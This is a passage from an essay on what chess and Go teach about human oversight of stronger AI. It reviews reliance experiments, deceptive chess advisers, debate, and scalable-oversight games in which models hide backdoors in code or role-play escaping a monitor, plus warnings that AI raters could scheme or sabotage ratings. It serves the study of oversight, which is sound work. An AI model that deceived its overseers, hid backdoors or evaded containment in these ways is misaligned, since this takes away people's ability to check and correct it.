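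Experiments outside chess have included wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants rejected correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent. They responded appropriately, by following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, in 61.8 per cent of trials when they saw only the AI's overall recommendation. This share rose to 63.9 per cent with explanations, and to 66.9 per cent when they also saw separate advice for each kind of data. Participants improved because they followed the AI more often, and they did not get better at telling correct advice from wrong.

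If the four versions of the experiment were about equally large, these figures imply that the AI was right in about 75 per cent of trials. On that assumption, participants rejected 39 per cent of its wrong advice and 28 per cent of its correct advice, a ratio of 1.4. When an adviser is right 75 per cent of the time, overriding it improves accuracy only if that ratio is above 3, so participants would have done better to follow every recommendation.

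*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning made participants more likely to rely on the AI when it was wrong. Highlighting the relevant text had no detectable effect. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice about mazes, though only when the mazes were hard.

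The effort of checking advice may explain some of the conflict. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research showing that people rely less on wrong advice when checking it is more worthwhile, and that sources can help them reject wrong answers they would accept if given only an explanation. A chess player can check at a glance whether a pawn attacks a king and a rook. Willis's deceptive AI claimed that a move gives White "an excellent knight", which is much harder to check and could be true of a losing position.

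### Is judging easier than choosing?

After the first game, Alex said he found it much easier to decide which recommended move was better than to find a good move himself. His advisers showed him many moves that he recognised as good but wouldn't have considered. He connected this with an OpenAI plan to have AI systems help with safety research. The plan assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it.

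This was probably true of the game he played, but most of the advice was good. Alex also treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal, which takes no chess skill. At move 21, a deceiver's mistake saved him from a queen move that the honest adviser supported. The game shows that a weak player can benefit from mostly good suggestions, but it is much weaker evidence on whether he could have spotted a well-prepared bad one.

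A reader of the second game argued that judging stops being easier when the gap in skill is too wide. A weak judge can then follow only general principles, such as keeping the king safe, which both sides can appeal to, but the right move depends on details the judge can't assess. Zane had noticed during the game that the advisers could hardly discuss anything more than a move or two ahead with Thibodeaux, and that Bekaert found it hard to justify his strategic advice against the deceivers' alternatives. Willis ran into the same difficulty because his readers couldn't follow concrete lines, and he thought both AIs could argue equally well from principles.

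The structure of chess suggests a more exact version of the objection. An adviser can show that a move is bad by giving one reply that refutes it and an answer to each attempted escape, but to show that a move is good, the adviser has to deal with every reply. Judging is therefore easy when a bad move has a short refutation and somebody points it out. The refutation of Thibodeaux's blunder was a single move, the capture of his queen, which even a beginner could have seen if he had stopped to look. The refutation in Willis's second position was too long for a much better player to understand, even with an engine running.

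A wider skill gap between the advisers and the judge hurts the judge because a stronger deceiver can find bad moves with longer refutations. An honest adviser as strong as the deceiver will see the refutation but may be unable to explain it to the judge. On this view, the gap matters less than whether the refutation is short enough for the judge to follow. A trial could test this by varying the skill gap and the length of the refutations separately, but none has done so yet.

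In chess, a judge who understands very little can still test the advice by having the advisers play out the position. The player in the open debate could have asked the deceptive AI to take White after its own recommended move and the honest one to take Black. White would probably have lost, and the player would not have needed to know which claim to question. A commenter on the first game saw this as a drawback of chess as a test, because with enough time the advisers can "basically just play out the game".

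## What carries over from board games to overseeing AI

Chess players can settle an argument about a position by playing it out, because the rules determine who wins even if onlookers understand little of the game. Arguments about an AI system's work can seldom be settled so clearly. People have still drawn lessons about AI oversight from the history of chess and Go, but those lessons conflict.

### Two readings of the history

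On the pessimistic reading, human oversight of AI will follow the same course as human help in chess, which improved engines' play for a few years before its effect became hard to detect or even harmful. Ciancarini and Pareschi explain that when a machine chooses moves far better than a person does, the person has few chances to improve a choice but can still spoil one, and so becomes an "asymmetric error channel". In the Google DeepMind paper *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) call it "the default trajectory" for AI alone to outperform human-AI teams consistently, and see little reason to keep people in most decisions if that happens. Shi and colleagues add that developers use human verdicts to train AI systems, so a hurried judge's errors can end up in the system itself.

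None of these researchers wants to remove people altogether. Ciancarini and Pareschi think people can still add value by setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions. They also think the boundary between useful and useless human input moves as machines improve, and that a contribution lost at one level may reappear at a higher one. The freestyle players who prepared openings and decided what their engines should search fit this description well.

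The hopeful reading is based on what people achieved with the machines, and its proponents' favourite source is Kasparov's remark about a weak human with a better process. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) quotes the remark and extends the centaur model to business analytics, citing research in which experts' intuition combined with an algorithm outperformed both the best algorithm and the best experts. Shoresh and Loewenstein were inspired by freestyle players who said they had found relative advantages over an already superhuman program. In Kasparov's later account, as *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) summarises it, people at first handled strategy and left tactics to the engine. As engines improved, people moved into "quality control", checking that the engine's moves fitted their broader plans.

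Much of the hopeful case for human oversight of stronger AI rests on the freestyle chess tournaments of 2005 to 2008, where, according to Shoresh and Loewenstein, centaurs outperformed the best machines playing alone. But that advantage was already shrinking by 2007, and engines are far stronger now. Later evidence from Go supports the case better. Professionals' own moves improved once they could study programs, and an amateur learned to beat KataGo after a computer search had exposed its weakness. In neither case, though, did a person improve a strong engine's play move by move.

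The two readings are compatible because the pessimists are mainly talking about playing strength, and the optimists about learning and checking. A person may add nothing to an engine's playing strength and still learn from the engine or catch it in a rare mistake.

### The same pattern outside chess

As in chess, people paired with a stronger AI tended to perform worse than the AI alone across the wider range of tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed in 2024. The experiments with stronger AI showed the largest drop from the AI's performance alone, but also the largest gain over the unaided human, 0.74 standard deviations on average.

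Average synergy also varied with the type of task. It was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The positive figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task is unlikely to be. Judging an AI system's output usually means choosing whether to accept or reject it, so the negative figure is the relevant one for oversight.

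These comparisons probably make teams look slightly worse than they are, because the analysts compared each team with whichever member had scored higher. When two members are about equally good, the higher score is partly due to luck. This bias can't explain why teams did well with weaker AI and badly with stronger AI.

The newer analysis covers generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies, so it offers some evidence on whether synergy has changed as systems have improved. Average synergy was lower than in 2024, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals (−0.52 to −0.18, against −0.39 to −0.07 in 2024) overlap too much to show a clear change. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experimenters had not randomly assigned tasks to this arrangement, so something else about the tasks may explain the difference.

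Both analyses compare different tasks at roughly one point in time. The history of centaur chess covers a single task over decades as the engines improved, so it remains useful despite the poor records.

Jain and colleagues combined human judgments with those of a more accurate AI and got better results than either achieved alone. People and an AI fact-checker judged whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of them and the majority vote of several people on 80.6 per cent. But the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI scored 60.5 per cent and the people 71.3 per cent. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

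Helping the people raised accuracy again, to 91.3 per cent, but the kind of help mattered. Individuals who saw the AI's search results and selected passages, but not its conclusions, improved from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did no worse on those it had judged wrongly. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict accepted more of its mistakes.

The 91.3 per cent figure may overstate how well the method works. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, and participants from earlier rounds could return with more practice. In a later round, individuals working alone scored 82.7 per cent on the full set, up from 75.1 at the start. By then the evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them do worse.

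The arrangement also relied on the AI having low confidence where it was likely to be wrong. Game programs don't always have this property. KataGo stayed confident while its ring of stones was in danger, so a rule that sent only low-confidence positions to people would not have sent them those positions.

Chess researchers have done little to test these methods on their own game. Only seven of the 84 recent studies in Ciancarini and Pareschi's mapping evaluated how well people and AI work together. Fewer than seven measured synergy, because some compared the team only with an unaided human. None of the seven involved a language model. The mapping leaves out the freestyle tournaments and all other work before 2023, and no second person independently classified the whole set, so the exact count deserves less weight than the general finding that such studies are scarce.

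### Strength and goals

The rules of chess define what every player wants from an engine, so a stronger engine is a better one, and a player who can't improve on its moves does well to copy them. Deferring to an AI system in the same way could be disastrous if it has a goal its users did not want, because greater ability would make it better at pursuing that goal. Oversight is harder without a fixed goal, since nobody can score the system's work as simply as a game. But the lack of a fixed goal also weakens the pessimistic comparison with chess, because the case for leaving the human out assumes that the machine is trying to do what the human wants.

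To detect an unwanted goal in an engine, a person has to work out what its moves are for, rather than find a better move, which is what adding playing strength requires. If someone secretly set a strong engine to avoid losing, with no preference for winning, a club player could not improve on most of its moves, but might notice over fifty games that it kept agreeing to draws in winning positions.

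Detection is much harder if the system behaves well nearly all the time. An engine that threw only one important game would leave no pattern, so the overseer would need enough chess skill to recognise the bad move when it came. In Deception Chess, the dishonest advisers gave a good deal of honest advice, and one player who chose mostly good moves still trusted the wrong adviser. Overseers can therefore rely on patterns of behaviour only if the system's unwanted goal affects its behaviour often enough to produce one.

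In a blog post about the DeepMind experiments, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues give a different reason for keeping people involved. They argue that human values keep changing and that an AI system is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without consulting them. They call humans "definitionally more accurate" than any AI on questions about human preferences.

One reader disagreed, arguing that people's answers are not a direct record of their values, because people answer differently in different contexts and may reject their own answers on reflection. The reader also expected AI systems to become able to predict how people would behave in new situations, in which case overseers could no longer count on being unpredictable to the system.

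Bridgers replied that "accuracy" had been a misleading word. She and her colleagues meant that something is a human value only if people hold it, which makes people the source of information about human values even when that information is hard to extract. They did not mean that randomly chosen people are good at stating or applying their values. She imagined a carefully selected group answering questions about what an AI system should do. The AI would turn their answers into draft principles, the group would criticise them, and the AI could challenge criticisms that seemed inconsistent.

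The reader accepted that people are the source but still thought the plan would fail. People's conclusions can depend on how someone frames an argument or on what they happen to have read, so being more careful would not lead them to one true answer. If an AI could predict the group's verdict accurately, the group would not need to meet. A real meeting would also give the AI more opportunity to manipulate the group's members.

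This reply depends on the prediction being accurate, and somebody would have to check at least some predictions against what real people decided. An AI could also predict the group's verdict perfectly and ignore it. So the objection is stronger against consulting people about every decision than against consulting them at all. Bridgers and colleagues' argument also has a limit, because people can be the source of a goal without being able to tell whether a piece of work serves it. A patient may be the best authority on wanting to recover but have no idea which drug will help. Chess provides no evidence about disputed values, but it shows how wide the gap can be between knowing the goal and judging the means, since every beginner knows that the aim is checkmate but often can't tell which moves help to achieve it.

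### Debate as a substitute for the play-out

People were sure that KataGo had misjudged its ring of stones because they could watch it lose them as the game played out. Some AI work can be checked in a similar way. A programmer can run code against tests, and a computer can verify a formal proof. But nobody can try a long-term policy twice from the same starting point, and some outputs are too dangerous to try at all. Oversight is harder in these cases, and some of the best evidence for the hopeful reading does not apply to them.

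Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a substitute in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person, who may know far less than either, picks the winner. Developers train both systems to win, which gives each a reason to expose the other's errors. The hope is that telling the truth becomes the best way to win.

A claim usually rests on other claims. Suppose that each rests on three more, through five levels. The bottom level then has 3⁵ = 243 claims, too many for a judge to check. In a debate, the opponent picks one of the first three to challenge. The other side defends it with three further claims, the opponent picks again, and after five choices the judge has to check only one.

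If the original answer is false but follows logically from the claims supporting it, at least one of those claims must be false. An honest opponent can choose that claim, then a false claim supporting it, and so on until the falsehood is simple enough for the judge to see. If the original answer and all its supporting claims are true, a dishonest opponent has nothing false to choose. Two strong chess players do something similar when they play out a position. Each picks the reply most likely to refute the other's move, so an onlooker doesn't have to examine the remaining lines.

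The most important difference between debate and chess is that a judge, rather than the rules, decides who has won. The honest debater also has to find the false claim and explain why it is false in a way the judge can follow. In Willis's second chess position, the refutation was too long for his player to follow even with an engine. Some questions may not break down into simple claims, and two capable systems could cooperate to deceive the judge.

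Experiments with human judges have given mixed results. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of earlier trials, debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Their own trial showed people two AI-written cases, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. People judged accuracy no better than they did without help. The debate didn't cause extra errors either, but people may have ignored it because it contained twice as much text as any other form of help. The AI wasn't trained to argue both sides, so the trial was a weak test of Irving, Christiano and Amodei's proposal.

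### Measuring oversight with ratings

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used the Elo rating system from chess to estimate how oversight changes as the capability gap grows. Language models played both sides of four games in which one side tried to get away with something and the other tried to prevent it. Each model's results in a game were used to calculate two Elo ratings, one as overseer and one as opponent.

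Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model was too weak to play properly, rise in a straight line, and level off once nothing remained to learn:

- game rating = E₁, if g is at most g₁
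- game rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- game rating = E₂, if g is at least g₂

Here g is the general rating, and the slope α is the number of points of game rating a model gains for each point of general ability. The researchers first tried the curve on a simple counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Stronger models wrote better programs for it, and the best found the perfect strategy and could improve no further. The draw ceiling in correspondence chess limits results in a similar way.

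In Mafia, the overseers are five villagers who must identify the one player secretly eliminating them. In Debate, the overseer judges a three-round argument between two models. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a malicious function in a program that must still pass its ordinary tests, and the overseer inspects the code. In Wargames, a role-play, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company, a monitor tries to contain it, and a third model decides what happens.

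| Game | How ratings changed with general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improved, debaters stayed level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improved, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitors improved, escaping AIs stayed about level | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. The steeper slope for judges is more encouraging, since it suggests that training a better judge could help even against very persuasive debaters. The judges' improvement appeared in three of the four question sets and was mostly absent in the fourth. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did not hide their backdoors any better, but more of the backdoors they wrote worked.

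The percentages in the table are calculated from the fitted lines, not measured in games across a 400-point gap. The calculation assumes that oversight proceeds in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Every stage must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. For each game, Engels and colleagues used the number of stages that gave the highest overall chance of success.

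An example with invented numbers shows when stages help. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point of game rating on both sides, and that overseer and opponent are evenly matched when their general ability is equal. Across a 400-point gap, the overseer has a 9 per cent chance of success. Splitting the gap into two equal stages gives a 24 per cent chance at each stage, but a less than 6 per cent chance of succeeding at both. If the task instead favours the overseer by 400 points, a single stage across the same gap gives an even chance, and two stages give 76 per cent each, or 58 per cent overall. Adding more stages would lower the overall chance.

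A chain of checkers can extend oversight across a wider gap in ability, but only on tasks where checking is already easier than cheating. In chess, a bad move favours the checker if its refutation is short, but probably not if it is long. Nobody seems to have rated chess players separately on how well they catch bad moves by a much stronger engine, though such a rating would be a good way to measure that skill.

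The estimates are weak evidence about human overseers. The models cheated because their instructions told them to, many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and the models only pretended to escape. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, but a flaw that a checker misses in one model could impair that model when it becomes the next checker. A gap of 400 points on Chatbot Arena is not equivalent to a gap of 400 points in chess. The finding most likely to hold despite these problems is that the slopes differed from game to game, so there may be no single capability gap at which oversight fails.

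### A helper with its own motives

A chess player who consults Stockfish knows that it isn't trying to make them lose, and professionals rely on this when they examine a strange move. People overseeing an AI system may not have that assurance. Jain and colleagues warn that future AI raters might scheme or sabotage the rating process, and conclude that people should not fully trust these raters without better ways to monitor them. This makes oversight harder and weakens the hopeful comparison with board games, since most of what centaurs and professionals achieved depended on an honest machine.

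The comparison fits some kinds of work better than others. King (2026) remarks in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that "nature is honest". A laboratory experiment may be noisy or hard to interpret, but the physical world isn't trying to mislead the scientist. If an AI system claims that a compound kills a bacterium, people can test the compound without trusting the system. They lose that protection if the system also runs the experiment and reports the result, or if its claim concerns something no experiment can test.

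Another approach is to add a helper that is separate from the adviser. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a person talks to a language model that may be trying to steer them, while a second model, the warden, reads the conversation. After each turn, the warden either sends the person a private warning or stays silent. It can't see the adviser's private reasoning, so it has to judge from what the adviser writes. The player in Deception Chess had no such helper, because each of his advisers might have been a liar. With a warden, the person has to trust the second system instead of the adviser, which is useful if that system is easier to vouch for, perhaps because it is weaker or has different training.

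### Slow feedback and costly mistakes

Chess players learn how they did within hours, and an engine can show them a blunder within seconds. Someone who approves an AI system's research plan or a change to a large piece of software may not learn for months whether it was a mistake, and may never learn that work they rejected was good. This makes oversight harder and weakens the hopeful comparison with Go professionals, who improved when they could get an evaluation of any move they wanted to try. The fact-checkers in the DeepMind experiments also improved with practice, but at a task where researchers could establish the correct answers.

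Jain and colleagues expect experts to have increasing trouble supplying reliable answers as AI systems overtake them, and without such answers nobody can measure whether a method of assistance is working. Chess avoids this problem when a game can be played to its end or a tablebase gives the result of a position, but an experimenter studying advice on economic policy has neither check.

The low stakes of board games matter just as much. Wang and colleagues could let their adversary lose to KataGo until it found a weakness. Overseers of a powerful AI system can experiment in the same way on copies in a test environment, but they can't safely leave every flaw to be discovered in use. Engels and colleagues warn that people may have a single opportunity to bring the first superhuman systems under control.

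Serious mistakes make oversight harder, but they also weaken the pessimistic reading, because the break-even rate for overrides changes when some errors are much worse than others. Suppose that one output in 10,000 would do serious harm, and that this harm is 1,000 times as bad as rejecting a good output. An overseer who catches half of the harmful outputs and rejects 1 per cent of the good ones would, over 10,000 outputs, reject about 100 good ones and have an even chance of stopping the harmful one. On average, the overseer would prevent as much harm as 500 mistaken rejections would do, five times the harm the overseer causes. If both kinds of error were equally bad, as they roughly are in a long series of chess games, the overseer's mistakes would outweigh the benefit by 200 to one.

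Expecting to catch half of such rare errors is optimistic, however. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so highly accurate output can cost more to check than mediocre output. It also cites Bastani and Cachon, who calculate that supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as the AI becomes more accurate. A correspondence chess player examines one position for days, while a reviewer who has approved 9,000 good outputs in a row has less reason to look closely at the next.

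Total errors can rise even as review becomes more accurate, if the number of outputs grows fast enough. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI-assisted development triples the applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. Having another AI do the checking doesn't fully solve this, because someone must verify that AI, and the chain of checks ends with a person whose time is limited.

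When a single failure is permanent, the risk of losing control grows with each round of oversight. If each round fails with probability p, the chance of getting through n rounds without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engels and colleagues use this to define a half-life for human control. With a 1 per cent risk per round, the chance of still having control falls to half after 69 rounds, or in less than six years at one round a month.
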